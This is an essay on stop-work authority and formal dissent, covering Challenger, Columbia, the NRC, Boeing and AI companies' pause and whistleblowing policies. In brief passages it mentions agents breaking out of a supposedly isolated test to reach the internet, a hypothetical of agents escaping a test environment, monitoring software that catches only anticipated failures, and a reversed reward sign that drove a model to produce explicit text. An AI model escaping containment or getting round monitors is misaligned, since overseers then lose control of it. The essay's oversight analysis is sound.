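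In construction, the usual advice is to stop, make the area safe and then tell a supervisor. Roads & Bridges' *Stopping Work is a Leadership Skill* argues that requiring workers to get permission first weakens their authority to stop work. Toyota can send help before the line stops because a badly fitted part does no harm while it moves a few metres, but a trench can collapse on someone in that time. Whether workers stop first or call for help first should therefore depend on how quickly the problem could cause harm.

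### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause costs money, and most suspicions turn out to be wrong. A company that cares only about expected losses should want its workers to pause when

h × L > M

Here h is the chance of harm if work continues, L is the loss if the harm happens, and M is the cost of pausing. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that continuing will cause a $500 million loss, and a pause would cost $2 million. The expected loss from continuing is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, so she should pause even though she is 99% sure nothing is wrong. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.4%.

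The rule assumes that the pause will avert the loss. If the people who respond have only a 30% chance of finding the fault, the pause saves $1.5 million on average, less than the $2 million it costs. Toyota's available team leaders raise the expected saving by making it more likely that someone finds the fault, and they lower the cost of the pause by shortening the time it takes.

Few people can tell a 0.3% chance from a 1% chance in the middle of a shift. A company can work out most of the risks in advance and list the conditions that justify a pause, such as an ambiguous result from a test of a critical barrier. The worker then has to recognise a listed condition instead of estimating a probability.

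The rule also reflects the company's interests, which differ from the engineer's. Her manager may blame her for the $2 million if she pauses and nothing is wrong, but nobody will know she risked $500 million if she carries on and nothing happens. A company that wants her to follow the rule has to accept many unnecessary pauses without holding them against anyone.

### Ten people with a cord

Giving more people the power to pause makes it likelier that someone will catch a danger, and also likelier that someone will stop safe work. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe job and a 30% chance of recognising a dangerous one. If ten people hold the power and judge independently, the chance that at least one stops a safe job is

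1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

and the chance that all ten miss a real danger is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

To decide whether that is a good bargain, one needs the costs. If f is the chance of an unwarranted stop and m is the chance of missing a danger, the average cost per job is

(1 − h) × f × M + h × (m × L + (1 − m) × M)

The table uses the earlier figures, with 1% of jobs dangerous and a loss of $500 million, and assumes that a pause always prevents the loss.

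| People who can pause | Safe job stopped | Danger missed | Average cost if a pause costs $2 million | Average cost if a pause costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% | $3.6 million | $3.5 million |
| 3 | 14% | 34% | $2.0 million | $1.7 million |
| 10 | 40% | 3% | $960,000 | $220,000 |
| 30 | 79% | Under 0.01% | $1.6 million | $160,000 |

Thirty people with the power to pause work do better than ten when pauses are cheap, but worse when pauses are expensive, because the thirty stop most of the safe jobs and there is little danger left for the extra twenty to catch. A company that makes pauses cheaper by shortening them can therefore give more people this power.

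Even the better arrangements produce mostly false alarms. With ten people able to stop the work and 1,000 jobs, about 400 stops would be unwarranted and about 10 would catch a real danger. Managers who see only about one good stop in forty may start to treat the cord as a nuisance, although at these prices it saves the company far more than it costs.

All of this assumes that the ten judge independently, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. People rarely judge independently when they look at the same gauge, have had the same training and can see one another's faces. ISHN's *The stop work authority approach* describes the bystander effect, in which people take others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the ten always reached the same verdict, they would miss 70% of dangers, as a single person would. If they shared one verdict in half of cases and judged independently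 in the rest, they would miss 36%.

The people on the Deepwater Horizon discussed the same pressure readings and accepted the same explanation for them, so there were fewer independent checks than people with the authority to stop work. One onshore engineer who looked at the readings without hearing that explanation might have been a better check than ten extra people on the rig.

### The unilateralist's curse

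Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a general form of this problem, in which several people who all want the best for everyone can each take a step that affects the whole group. If each acts on personal judgement alone, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because the person who most overestimates its benefits can take it alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may be the bidder who most overvalued the item.

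Bostrom and his co-authors propose countering the unilateralist's curse with a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. A group might vote, talk before anyone acts, or adopt a norm of deferring to what the others believe, as suggested on the EA Forum.

If ten people each hold a veto, the most pessimistic of them decides whether the project continues. The same reasoning applies to launching a dangerous product. Suppose five companies could each release a harmful model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This reasoning therefore supports requiring several people to agree before a release, as well as limiting how many people hold a veto.

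Deference can be dangerous too. Keith deferred to colleagues he thought knew better, much as a principle of conformity would recommend. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the paper proposing this principle concedes that history does not clearly support it.

The objection to acting alone is much weaker when others can quickly reverse the action. A group loses only an hour if a worker wrongly stops a job for that long, but nobody can recall the copies if a company wrongly publishes a model's weights. A short pause also lets the group discuss the danger after work has stopped, rather than while the danger grows.

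### Who restarts the work?

A pause that anyone can call should be short, because the more a pause disrupts work, the fewer people can safely have the power to call one. It should also prompt a quick review by someone who understands the system and has time to look. If the reviewer doesn't arrive until the next day, every pause becomes very disruptive, and workers will soon learn to call one only when they are certain something is wrong.

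Someone other than the person who paused the work should decide when to restart it. Otherwise the pause becomes a veto, and the most anxious of the ten people who can pause it controls the project. The manager responsible for the deadline is also a poor choice, because a manager who could restart the work immediately could disregard the pause. The best choice is a technically competent person outside the team who is accountable for both needless delays and missed dangers.

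The company must also decide what happens if the reviewer hasn't reached a decision by the deadline. At Toyota the line stops, so the people who were slow to respond bear the consequences. If work resumed automatically instead, a reviewer could overrule any worker by doing nothing. But an indefinite halt would let a busy reviewer block the work unintentionally. A reasonable compromise is to keep the work paused and send the decision to a named superior, who has a few hours to make it.

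These rules follow from the arithmetic and the cases, but no study has compared them with the alternatives. They suit work that people can safely interrupt. Stopping a surgeon halfway through an operation, or a drilling crew while it is controlling a well, may be more dangerous than letting them reach a stable point. In such work, a stop could take effect at the next stable point, much as Toyota's line stops at a fixed position.

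### Who can halt an AI training run?

In 2019 OpenAI was training a language model to produce text that people rated highly. A programming error reversed the sign of the ratings, so the system rewarded the model for whatever people liked least. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's cord, which would have allowed any rater to stop the training, could have prevented it.

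Pausing a training run is fairly cheap compared with pausing an oil well. The software regularly saves its progress, so the main loss is computing time. If a run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a four-hour pause costs $400,000 and a full day costs $2.4 million. The four-hour pause is worthwhile if it averts a more than 0.08% chance of losing $500 million. The company can reduce the cost further by running another experiment on the idle chips, much as the water company sent its crews to other jobs.

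Most of what AI developers have published about stopping work concerns decisions by senior people about releases. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. When Delaware's attorney general agreed to the company's restructuring in October 2025, the terms confirmed that the committee could halt even a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds allowed.

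Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving training and release decisions. If a model might need stronger safeguards, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether to release it, and they had to tell the board and a separate oversight trust before releasing it. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 required an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before the company released a model that had reached certain dangerous capabilities.

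The Safety Advisory Group advises, while OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's officer hold something close to a veto. Requiring senior approval for a release is sensible because a release is hard to undo. But these documents do not describe a general right for the engineer on duty to pause a run. Many engineers are presumably technically able to stop one. If they also had recognised authority, they would know in advance that the company would not punish an honest mistake, and somebody would be obliged to respond.

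The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and a committee that rules on releases might never have considered that test. If an engineer with the authority to pause the tests had done so in May, when OpenAI noticed irregular activity, the pause would have delayed an evaluation without making customers wait.

Agents can also do a lot of damage before a person notices. In a Toyota factory, either a worker or a machine's sensor can trigger the signal, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute. An AI company could have its monitoring software pause every agent as soon as one reached the internet from a supposedly isolated test, and require a person outside the team to approve the restart. The engineers and raters would still need their own way to stop the work, because the software would catch only the failures its designers had anticipated.

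## What should happen when an expert disagrees with the decision?

Pausing dangerous work gives people time to argue, but someone still has to decide, and an expert may think the decision is wrong. Some organisations allow formal dissent, a recorded disagreement that a higher or independent authority must answer. NASA adopted such a procedure after losing two space shuttles. Before each loss, engineers had raised concerns that senior officials never heard or did not pursue.

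### The night before Challenger's launch

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, but hot gas had leaked through it. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them.

The day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that it would be far colder than any previous one. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings and make them seal the joint too slowly. According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the engineers presented their data on a conference call at about 8:45 that evening, and their vice president, Robert Lund, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.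 The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

NASA's managers disputed the evidence. One pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. When they asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

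Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

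Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, the company tried to prove the opposite, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held.

If the evidence suggests a 10% chance of disaster, a manager who launches only if engineers can show that the risk is below 1% will wait, while one who waits only if they can show that it is above 50% will launch. Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to overrule him. His data were thin, but that is a reason to wait if the launch team has to prove that the flight is safe. A researcher who suspects that a new AI model is dangerous may be in a similar position, with a few worrying observations and no reliable probability.

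Managers at Marshall also did not tell Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the disagreement. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, had advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. Late that night Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, telephoned Aldrich about bad weather where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the matter had been resolved at his level and that no launch rule had required him to pass it on.

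After the accident, the commission's chairman asked the launch director, the director of the Kennedy Space Center, the head of space flight and Aldrich whether they had known of Thiokol's objections. None of them had. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. He had an obvious reason to say so afterwards, but neither he nor the other three had the chance to weigh the objections.

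The NASA officials above Mulloy also did not know about a formal constraint that Marshall had placed on launches in July 1985 because of damage to the seals. Mulloy had both imposed the constraint and waived it for six consecutive flights.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they or their managers made three requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the military might have been able to take.

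Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed one of the requests for pictures to his own department. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote. The other requests led two managers to contact the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the damage, whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. The managers said no, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

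A manager told those engineers that NASA would seek pictures only if they had a "mandatory need", a term they did not understand. They needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad to get the pictures. This reversed the burden of proof much as the Challenger call had. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

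Ham said that she had never received a formal request for pictures and that none of the engineers who wanted them had approached her, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). Rocha later said he regretted not speaking up, CBS News reports. Both accounts can be true, because he had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this made the pictures seem like something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. His team took the cancellation as a final answer to its request, although NASA had partly been responding to a different one.

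An independent safety office did not help. When NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for pictures, he said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. Pictures might not have saved the crew, although investigators later thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue them. The managers gave up the chance to find out because they relied on an answer from people who were not studying the damage.

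### A second chain of command

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that the board wanted headquarters to fund this authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA (2013) traces its technical authority and its protection of dissenting opinions to the board's findings.

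NASA first tried a system of specially appointed experts, modelled on the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It later moved to a structure in which project managers run the project, while engineering and safety staff have separate reporting chains and funding. Medical staff also have their own chain. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records a decision to keep the independent funding.

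Under this arrangement, a project manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement has to ask the technical authority for a waiver. Mulloy, who imposed a constraint on the boosters and then waived it six times, could not have issued those waivers on his own.

A governance handbook from NASA (2020), revised in December 2023, sets out what an employee can do about a decision. The employee can agree, disagree but support the decision anyway, or raise a formal dissent. The last of these works as follows:

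1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go on record.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions, their reasons and what they recommend.
3. They present their views together to the next level of management in each chain involved.
4. If the dissenter is not satisfied, the dissent can go up a level at a time, as far as NASA's Administrator.

An official who rejects the dissent has to explain why, both to the dissenter and to the officials above. Applied to the Challenger call, that rule would have required somebody to tell Aldrich that Thiokol's engineers objected and to explain why NASA was launching anyway. But the procedure might not have covered Boisjoly, because he worked for a contractor and the handbook applies to contractors only as far as their contracts specify. The handbook was due to expire in January 2025, so some details may have changed.

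The procedure could repeat one of the mistakes made before the 1986 Challenger launch. The handbook says a dissent must rest on "a clear and sound rationale", and Hyde and colleagues call the process "data-driven". This standard discourages vague objections, but it could also exclude a warning like Boisjoly's, because he had little data. A reviewer should ask whether the dissenter has given a good reason to doubt that the work is safe, without requiring proof that it will fail.

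### Starliner, two decades later

NASA had used these arrangements for nearly twenty years when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Several thrusters failed during the approach, and the crew temporarily lost full control. An investigation NASA published in February 2026 found faults in the spacecraft, but the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failures were in NASA's leadership and decision-making, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Aerospace America reports that NASA's desire for a second company that could fly crews to the station sometimes overrode concerns about technical problems.

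Michael Roberto, a management scholar who studied the loss of Columbia, recalls that NASA's culture in 2003 had made it hard for technical experts to dissent or share bad news. He sees many of the same difficulties in the new Starliner report (Roberto, 2026, *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*).

An engineer who objects to a risk also needs to know who has the authority to accept it. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, who said that for an excessive time "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear." Declaring a mishap soon after the capsule docked would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation, but NASA did not do so.

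Even so, NASA eventually judged Starliner unsafe for the astronauts' return. It brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home in another company's spacecraft. People who doubted the capsule got the result they wanted on the decision that mattered most to the crew.

Another limit of appealing up the chain is that the last appeal goes to the head of the agency, who may already support the disputed policy. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator a letter of formal dissent about cuts and changes that the White House wanted, according to Flying. They also described a climate of fear that silenced staff.

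### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has two procedures for its own staff, and they apply at different times.

Non-concurrence applies while a document is still a draft. Suppose an NRC engineer disagrees with an inspection report that is about to go out. The engineer explains the objection on a form, a supervisor adds comments, and the manager responsible for the report writes a response. The form stays with the draft, so whoever signs the report sees the objection before signing. The manager can still issue the report unchanged. If the engineer wants, the objection can be made public with the report.

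An employee files a Differing Professional Opinion to challenge a position that the NRC has already adopted. A senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people who had no direct part in the disputed decision, and the employee can suggest names for one seat. The panel investigates and reports to the manager, who decides. The NRC has aimed for a decision within about four months, with extensions for difficult cases. An employee who loses can appeal, usually to the NRC's top staff official. When the case closes, the agency publishes a short summary, and it can release the file if the employee agrees.

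In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a Differing Professional Opinion. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner showed it was safe. The panel that reviewed his opinion disagreed, because the plant had already been assessed against a stronger earthquake on another fault. The manager who received the panel's report rejected Peck's position in May 2014, and the NRC's top staff official turned down his appeal that September.

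Unlike Boisjoly and Rocha, Peck got written reasons from people outside the original dispute. But he waited about fourteen months for the final answer, and the plant kept running while he waited. If he had been right, the procedure would have left the danger in place throughout. The dispute became widely known only when the Associated Press reported on it, shortly before the NRC decided the appeal.

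The NRC has roughly 3,000 employees, who typically file only a handful of these opinions a year. The low number could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file. An internal NRC study of reprisal, released in 2018, found that some people who had used the two procedures believed their careers had suffered, and that others were reluctant to speak up. The study relied on staff perceptions, so it cannot show how often managers actually retaliated, but expecting retaliation can be enough to deter people from filing.

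Some staff have bypassed both procedures. In 2016, seven NRC electrical engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens over a fault that could leave a reactor's emergency equipment without proper power. Anyone can file such a petition, and the agency must respond publicly.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw it. Each representative formally had more power than a NASA dissenter, because a refusal to sign could hold up an approval, but their salaries came from Boeing, which was seeking the approval.

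In 2016 Boeing surveyed these representatives. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey became public through a House of Representatives investigation of the MAX. Two of the planes had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that responded to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

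The House committee's 2020 report found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to that software in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Some of the representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. They may not have seen why it mattered, so pressure does not fully explain their silence. But they worked among colleagues who wanted the aircraft approved, and nobody outside Boeing was likely to ask them about the test.

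FAA managers also accepted Boeing's design for the MAX's rudder cables over the objections of the agency's own specialists, who wanted better protection against fragments from a broken engine.

In 2020 Congress made it illegal to interfere with the representatives' work. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of them, and about a third described problems such as pressure or a lack of independence. The sample was small and the FAA's questions differed from those in Boeing's survey, so the two percentages are not comparable. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the system had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and whom to furlough.

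The pressure continued, according to the FAA. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, alleging among other things that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not comply. By the FAA's account the representative was right, and the law protected that judgement, but a colleague with a deadline still had a reason to argue. NASA funds its technical authorities separately, which deals with the problem more directly than a ban on pressure does.

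### What makes a dissent hard to ignore

The cases suggest that a procedure needs four features: an official answers the objection in writing, someone outside the project makes or reviews the decision, there is a deadline, and a named person accepts the remaining risk.

| Procedure | Written answer | Decision-maker outside the project | Deadline | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA formal dissent | Explanation required; the case goes on record | Yes, on appeal | "Timely", with no fixed limit | The programme or project manager |
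| NRC non-concurrence | Yes | Not required | Before the document goes out | The official who signs |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | Yes | A panel advises; a senior manager decides | About four months, extendable | The senior manager, or the official who hears the appeal |

**A written answer** forces an official to address the objection itself. Mulloy and Reinartz could tell their superiors that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it, because nobody had to pass on Boisjoly's reasons or explain why they were wrong. A written answer also gives the dissenter something specific to appeal against, and lets an investigator see what the official knew.

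**A decision-maker outside the project** is valuable because the people running it are already committed to their earlier decisions. Columbia's managers had agreed before an earlier flight that loose foam was an acceptable risk, so taking the new foam strike seriously meant admitting that they might have been wrong. But the outsider has to be willing to disagree with the project's managers. NASA's safety chief was outside the shuttle programme but still deferred to it.

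**A deadline** for answering a dissent has to fit the time available for the decision. Goddard, one of NASA's space centres, has seven levels of technical authority above a project's lead engineer. If each took a week, a dissent would take seven weeks to reach the Administrator and get an answer, but Thiokol's engineers had only about twelve hours to contest the Challenger launch. A centre's director can ask for a faster hearing, but only if the director knows about the dispute. For urgent cases, the procedure should let a dissenter go straight to a senior official who is on call, and should specify whether work must stop until that official answers. Otherwise, the dissenter has to rely on someone with the power to halt the work.

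**Naming who accepts the risk** makes it harder to overrule an expert casually. A manager might think again if he or she had to sign a statement that the seals may fail, the contractor's engineers oppose the launch, and NASA will launch anyway. Naming that person also tells the dissenter whom to persuade, which Starliner's engineers could not easily have known.

No study has separated the effects of these four features. The argument for them comes from disasters, which investigators study already knowing that the dissenters were right. Many other engineers have presumably objected to launches that went well.

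### Delay, ritual and blurred responsibility

One drawback of formal dissent is "churn", Hyde and colleagues' word for disputes that drag on without a decision. An engineer may disagree strongly but not file, and keep arguing after the project has moved on. The threat of a formal dissent may also hold up the project, or an engineer may file, lose and keep objecting. A deadline helps in the first two cases, because an engineer who has neither filed nor withdrawn by then can no longer hold up the work. In the third, the engineer has had an answer, and managers can reasonably expect the work to go ahead unless new evidence appears.

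Ritual objections are harder to prevent. If a company blames people who failed to object before an accident, its experts have a reason to object to everything. Suppose 1% of decisions are dangerous, and a careful expert dissents from 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. The chance that a decision is dangerous, given that the expert dissents, is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

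If the same expert also starts to dissent from 60% of safe decisions, the figure falls to about 1.5%, and managers learn almost nothing from the objection. NASA's insistence on a clear rationale is partly a defence against this. Requiring the dissenter to help write down the agreed facts is probably a better defence, because it takes some effort but doesn't require proof of danger.

Managers can also follow the procedure without seriously considering the objections. They can invite objections, file them, send a standard reply and cite the file as evidence that they took care. Asking at the end of a call whether anyone disagrees can be a formality too. Nobody spoke up when Reinartz asked, although Thiokol's engineers had spent the evening arguing against the launch.

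The last objection is that two chains of command leave nobody clearly responsible. A project manager may take more risks, believing that the technical authority will catch any mistake, while the technical authority may assume that the manager knows the project better. NASA tries to prevent this by stating that the programme or project manager remains ultimately responsible for safety. The written rule is clear, but it makes a manager with a schedule to meet responsible for the result while an engineer without one controls the requirements. When they disagree, the dispute goes up both chains, which meet only near the top. The official who settles it should sign for the risk, because only that official has heard both sides and had the power to choose between them.

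## How do the reporting channels inside AI companies work?

An AI researcher with a safety concern usually raises it first with a colleague or a manager. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the next step is the company's formal internal channel. California has required the largest developers to have one since January 2026, but it leaves most of the design to them.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a large frontier developer to give covered employees a way to report anonymously. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The company must then update the reporter monthly on its investigation and what it has done in response.

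The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. According to Greenberg Traurig, employees must also receive written notice of their rights every year and acknowledge it. Illinois's SB 315 has the same rule about an anonymous channel and monthly updates.

A company needs a two-way messaging system to update an anonymous reporter. Usually an outside firm runs a website where the reporter files the concern and receives a password, then logs in later to read and answer the company's questions. Unlike NASA's system for pilots, this one can deliver an answer while hiding the reporter's identity. However, a manager may still guess who wrote a report if only three people could have written it.

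Monthly updates should ease the fear that nobody will act on a report, but a company could comply by writing every month that its review is continuing. The law sets no deadline for a decision, does not require an independent recipient for reports and provides no appeal. LawAI values the quarterly briefings because they let the board see how managers handle reports, but the briefings are too slow for a dispute about a model that the company plans to release next week.

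Outsiders also struggle to tell which companies the rule covers, because companies seldom disclose how much computing power they use to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information. The number is probably higher now.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published its reporting policy that October, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), took effect in January and applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

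OpenAI's policy divides reports into two kinds. Misconduct is behaviour that breaks a law or company policy, such as fraud or harassment. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

| Stage | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Target of two business days | No target |
| Who examines it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with experts on the subject |
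| Question they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and word of the outcome | Word that the review has ended |
| Possible results | Discipline; changes to company policy | No further action, or escalation to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
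| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30–45 days, for some complaints | None mentioned |

OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern "is not considered a formal investigation". An employee who reports that a model's safeguards are too weak therefore has no set date for a reply or a finding, while one who reports a colleague for padding expenses can expect both, with the reply coming within days.

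AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the previous version and found that the new one significantly or partly addressed eight. AIWI counts the new deadlines among the main improvements, but they apply only to misconduct.

AIWI also found that the policy does not commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates, quarterly briefings or annual notice. The law applies regardless, and OpenAI may provide all three, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect them.

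### Does OpenAI's reason hold up?

OpenAI gives two reasons for treating safety concerns differently. Evaluating these concerns takes a lot of context, so the company prefers that people raise them during ordinary work. People can also disagree about them in good faith, so some employees will remain dissatisfied with the result.

An investigator can establish as fact whether someone copied a file, but not whether safeguards are strong enough, and looking for a culprit would make colleagues defensive. OpenAI's reviewers also ask a useful question. On the night before Challenger's launch, the answer would have been no, because the head of the shuttle programme had not heard the engineers' objections.

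These are reasons for a different procedure, but they don't explain why it has fewer guarantees. The American nuclear regulator also has to handle good-faith disagreements between experts, and its process includes a panel, a target date and an appeal. OpenAI's policy does not promise the reporter an explanation, name the person who accepts the remaining risk or offer an appeal. A company can also acknowledge a report within two days, however difficult the safety question is.

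The reviewers can also close a concern without deciding whether it is correct. Suppose an engineer warns that agents could escape from a test environment. The Compliance team learns that the security group discussed this risk and that its head approved the test. The team may then close the concern on the grounds that the company made a business decision with the appropriate people involved. The test continues, and the engineer may never learn why the security group thought it was safe.

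The two tracks also overlap. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If an engineer reports that the company released a model without running a test the framework requires, the right track depends on whether someone skipped the test deliberately. The engineer is unlikely to know that, and the company would normally have to investigate to find out.

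Whether the company ran a required test is a question of fact, so the argument about good-faith disagreement doesn't apply. Breaking a published framework also violates SB 53, and OpenAI's policy counts even unintentional breaches of AI safety law as misconduct. The simplest fix would be to send every alleged breach of the Preparedness Framework to the investigators and keep the other track for matters of judgement.

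Employees who distrust both tracks can go to a government agency without telling OpenAI first, and the policy directs them to the California attorney general's hotline. Going to a journalist is much riskier because the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union describes the limited cases in which EU law protects such leaks.

An internal policy is also weaker than a law. AIWI points out that most American employers can dismiss staff at will and that their policies rarely create rights a court would enforce. It advises anyone with a serious concern to consult a lawyer before using an internal channel.

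AIWI also cites a figure that 95% of retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But most people who win SEC awards also raise the problem internally first. If most people report to their employer first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, so the figure is weak evidence that internal reporting is more dangerous.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

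Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praises the company for doing so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, although SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later. The policy covers only suspected non-compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies.

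The policy is written for employees and board members, and AIWI thinks it also covers research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can report through a platform run by NAVEX, an outside company. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if it concerns the officer's behaviour.

Anthropic's channel covers reports that the company broke a published promise, which OpenAI's policy handles badly. Whether the company kept a promise is usually a factual question, and Anthropic's policy provides for an investigation. An engineer who finds that the company skipped a required test does not have to show that anyone meant to skip it.

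One weakness is that Anthropic itself writes the commitments that its employees can report it for breaking. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in 2026. Once a company withdraws a commitment, its employees can no longer report a breach of it, even if they think withdrawing it was dangerous.

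The officer who receives reports has also had the job of approving releases, so a report that a release lacked a required test could reach the person who approved it. Sending reports about the officer to the president only partly solves this, because the reporter may not know who approved the release, and the president is also an executive with an interest in the company's success. A board committee or Anthropic's separate oversight trust would be more independent.

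The Future of Life Institute also gives Anthropic no points for acknowledging reports within seven days or giving feedback within three months. On these two criteria, Anthropic's channel is no better than OpenAI's track for safety concerns.

In late 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its rules also covered credible safety concerns that didn't involve a breach of a specific policy. The policies are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell who would receive such a concern or what the recipient would have to do.

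### What the other companies disclose

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, "Publish Your Policies", to get AI companies to publish at least their whistleblowing policies and preferably also results, such as how many reports they receive and how many reporters complain of retaliation. More than 35 people and organisations have joined. AIWI argues that a policy contains no trade secrets and that outsiders can point out its defects. It accepts that a good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment.

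According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

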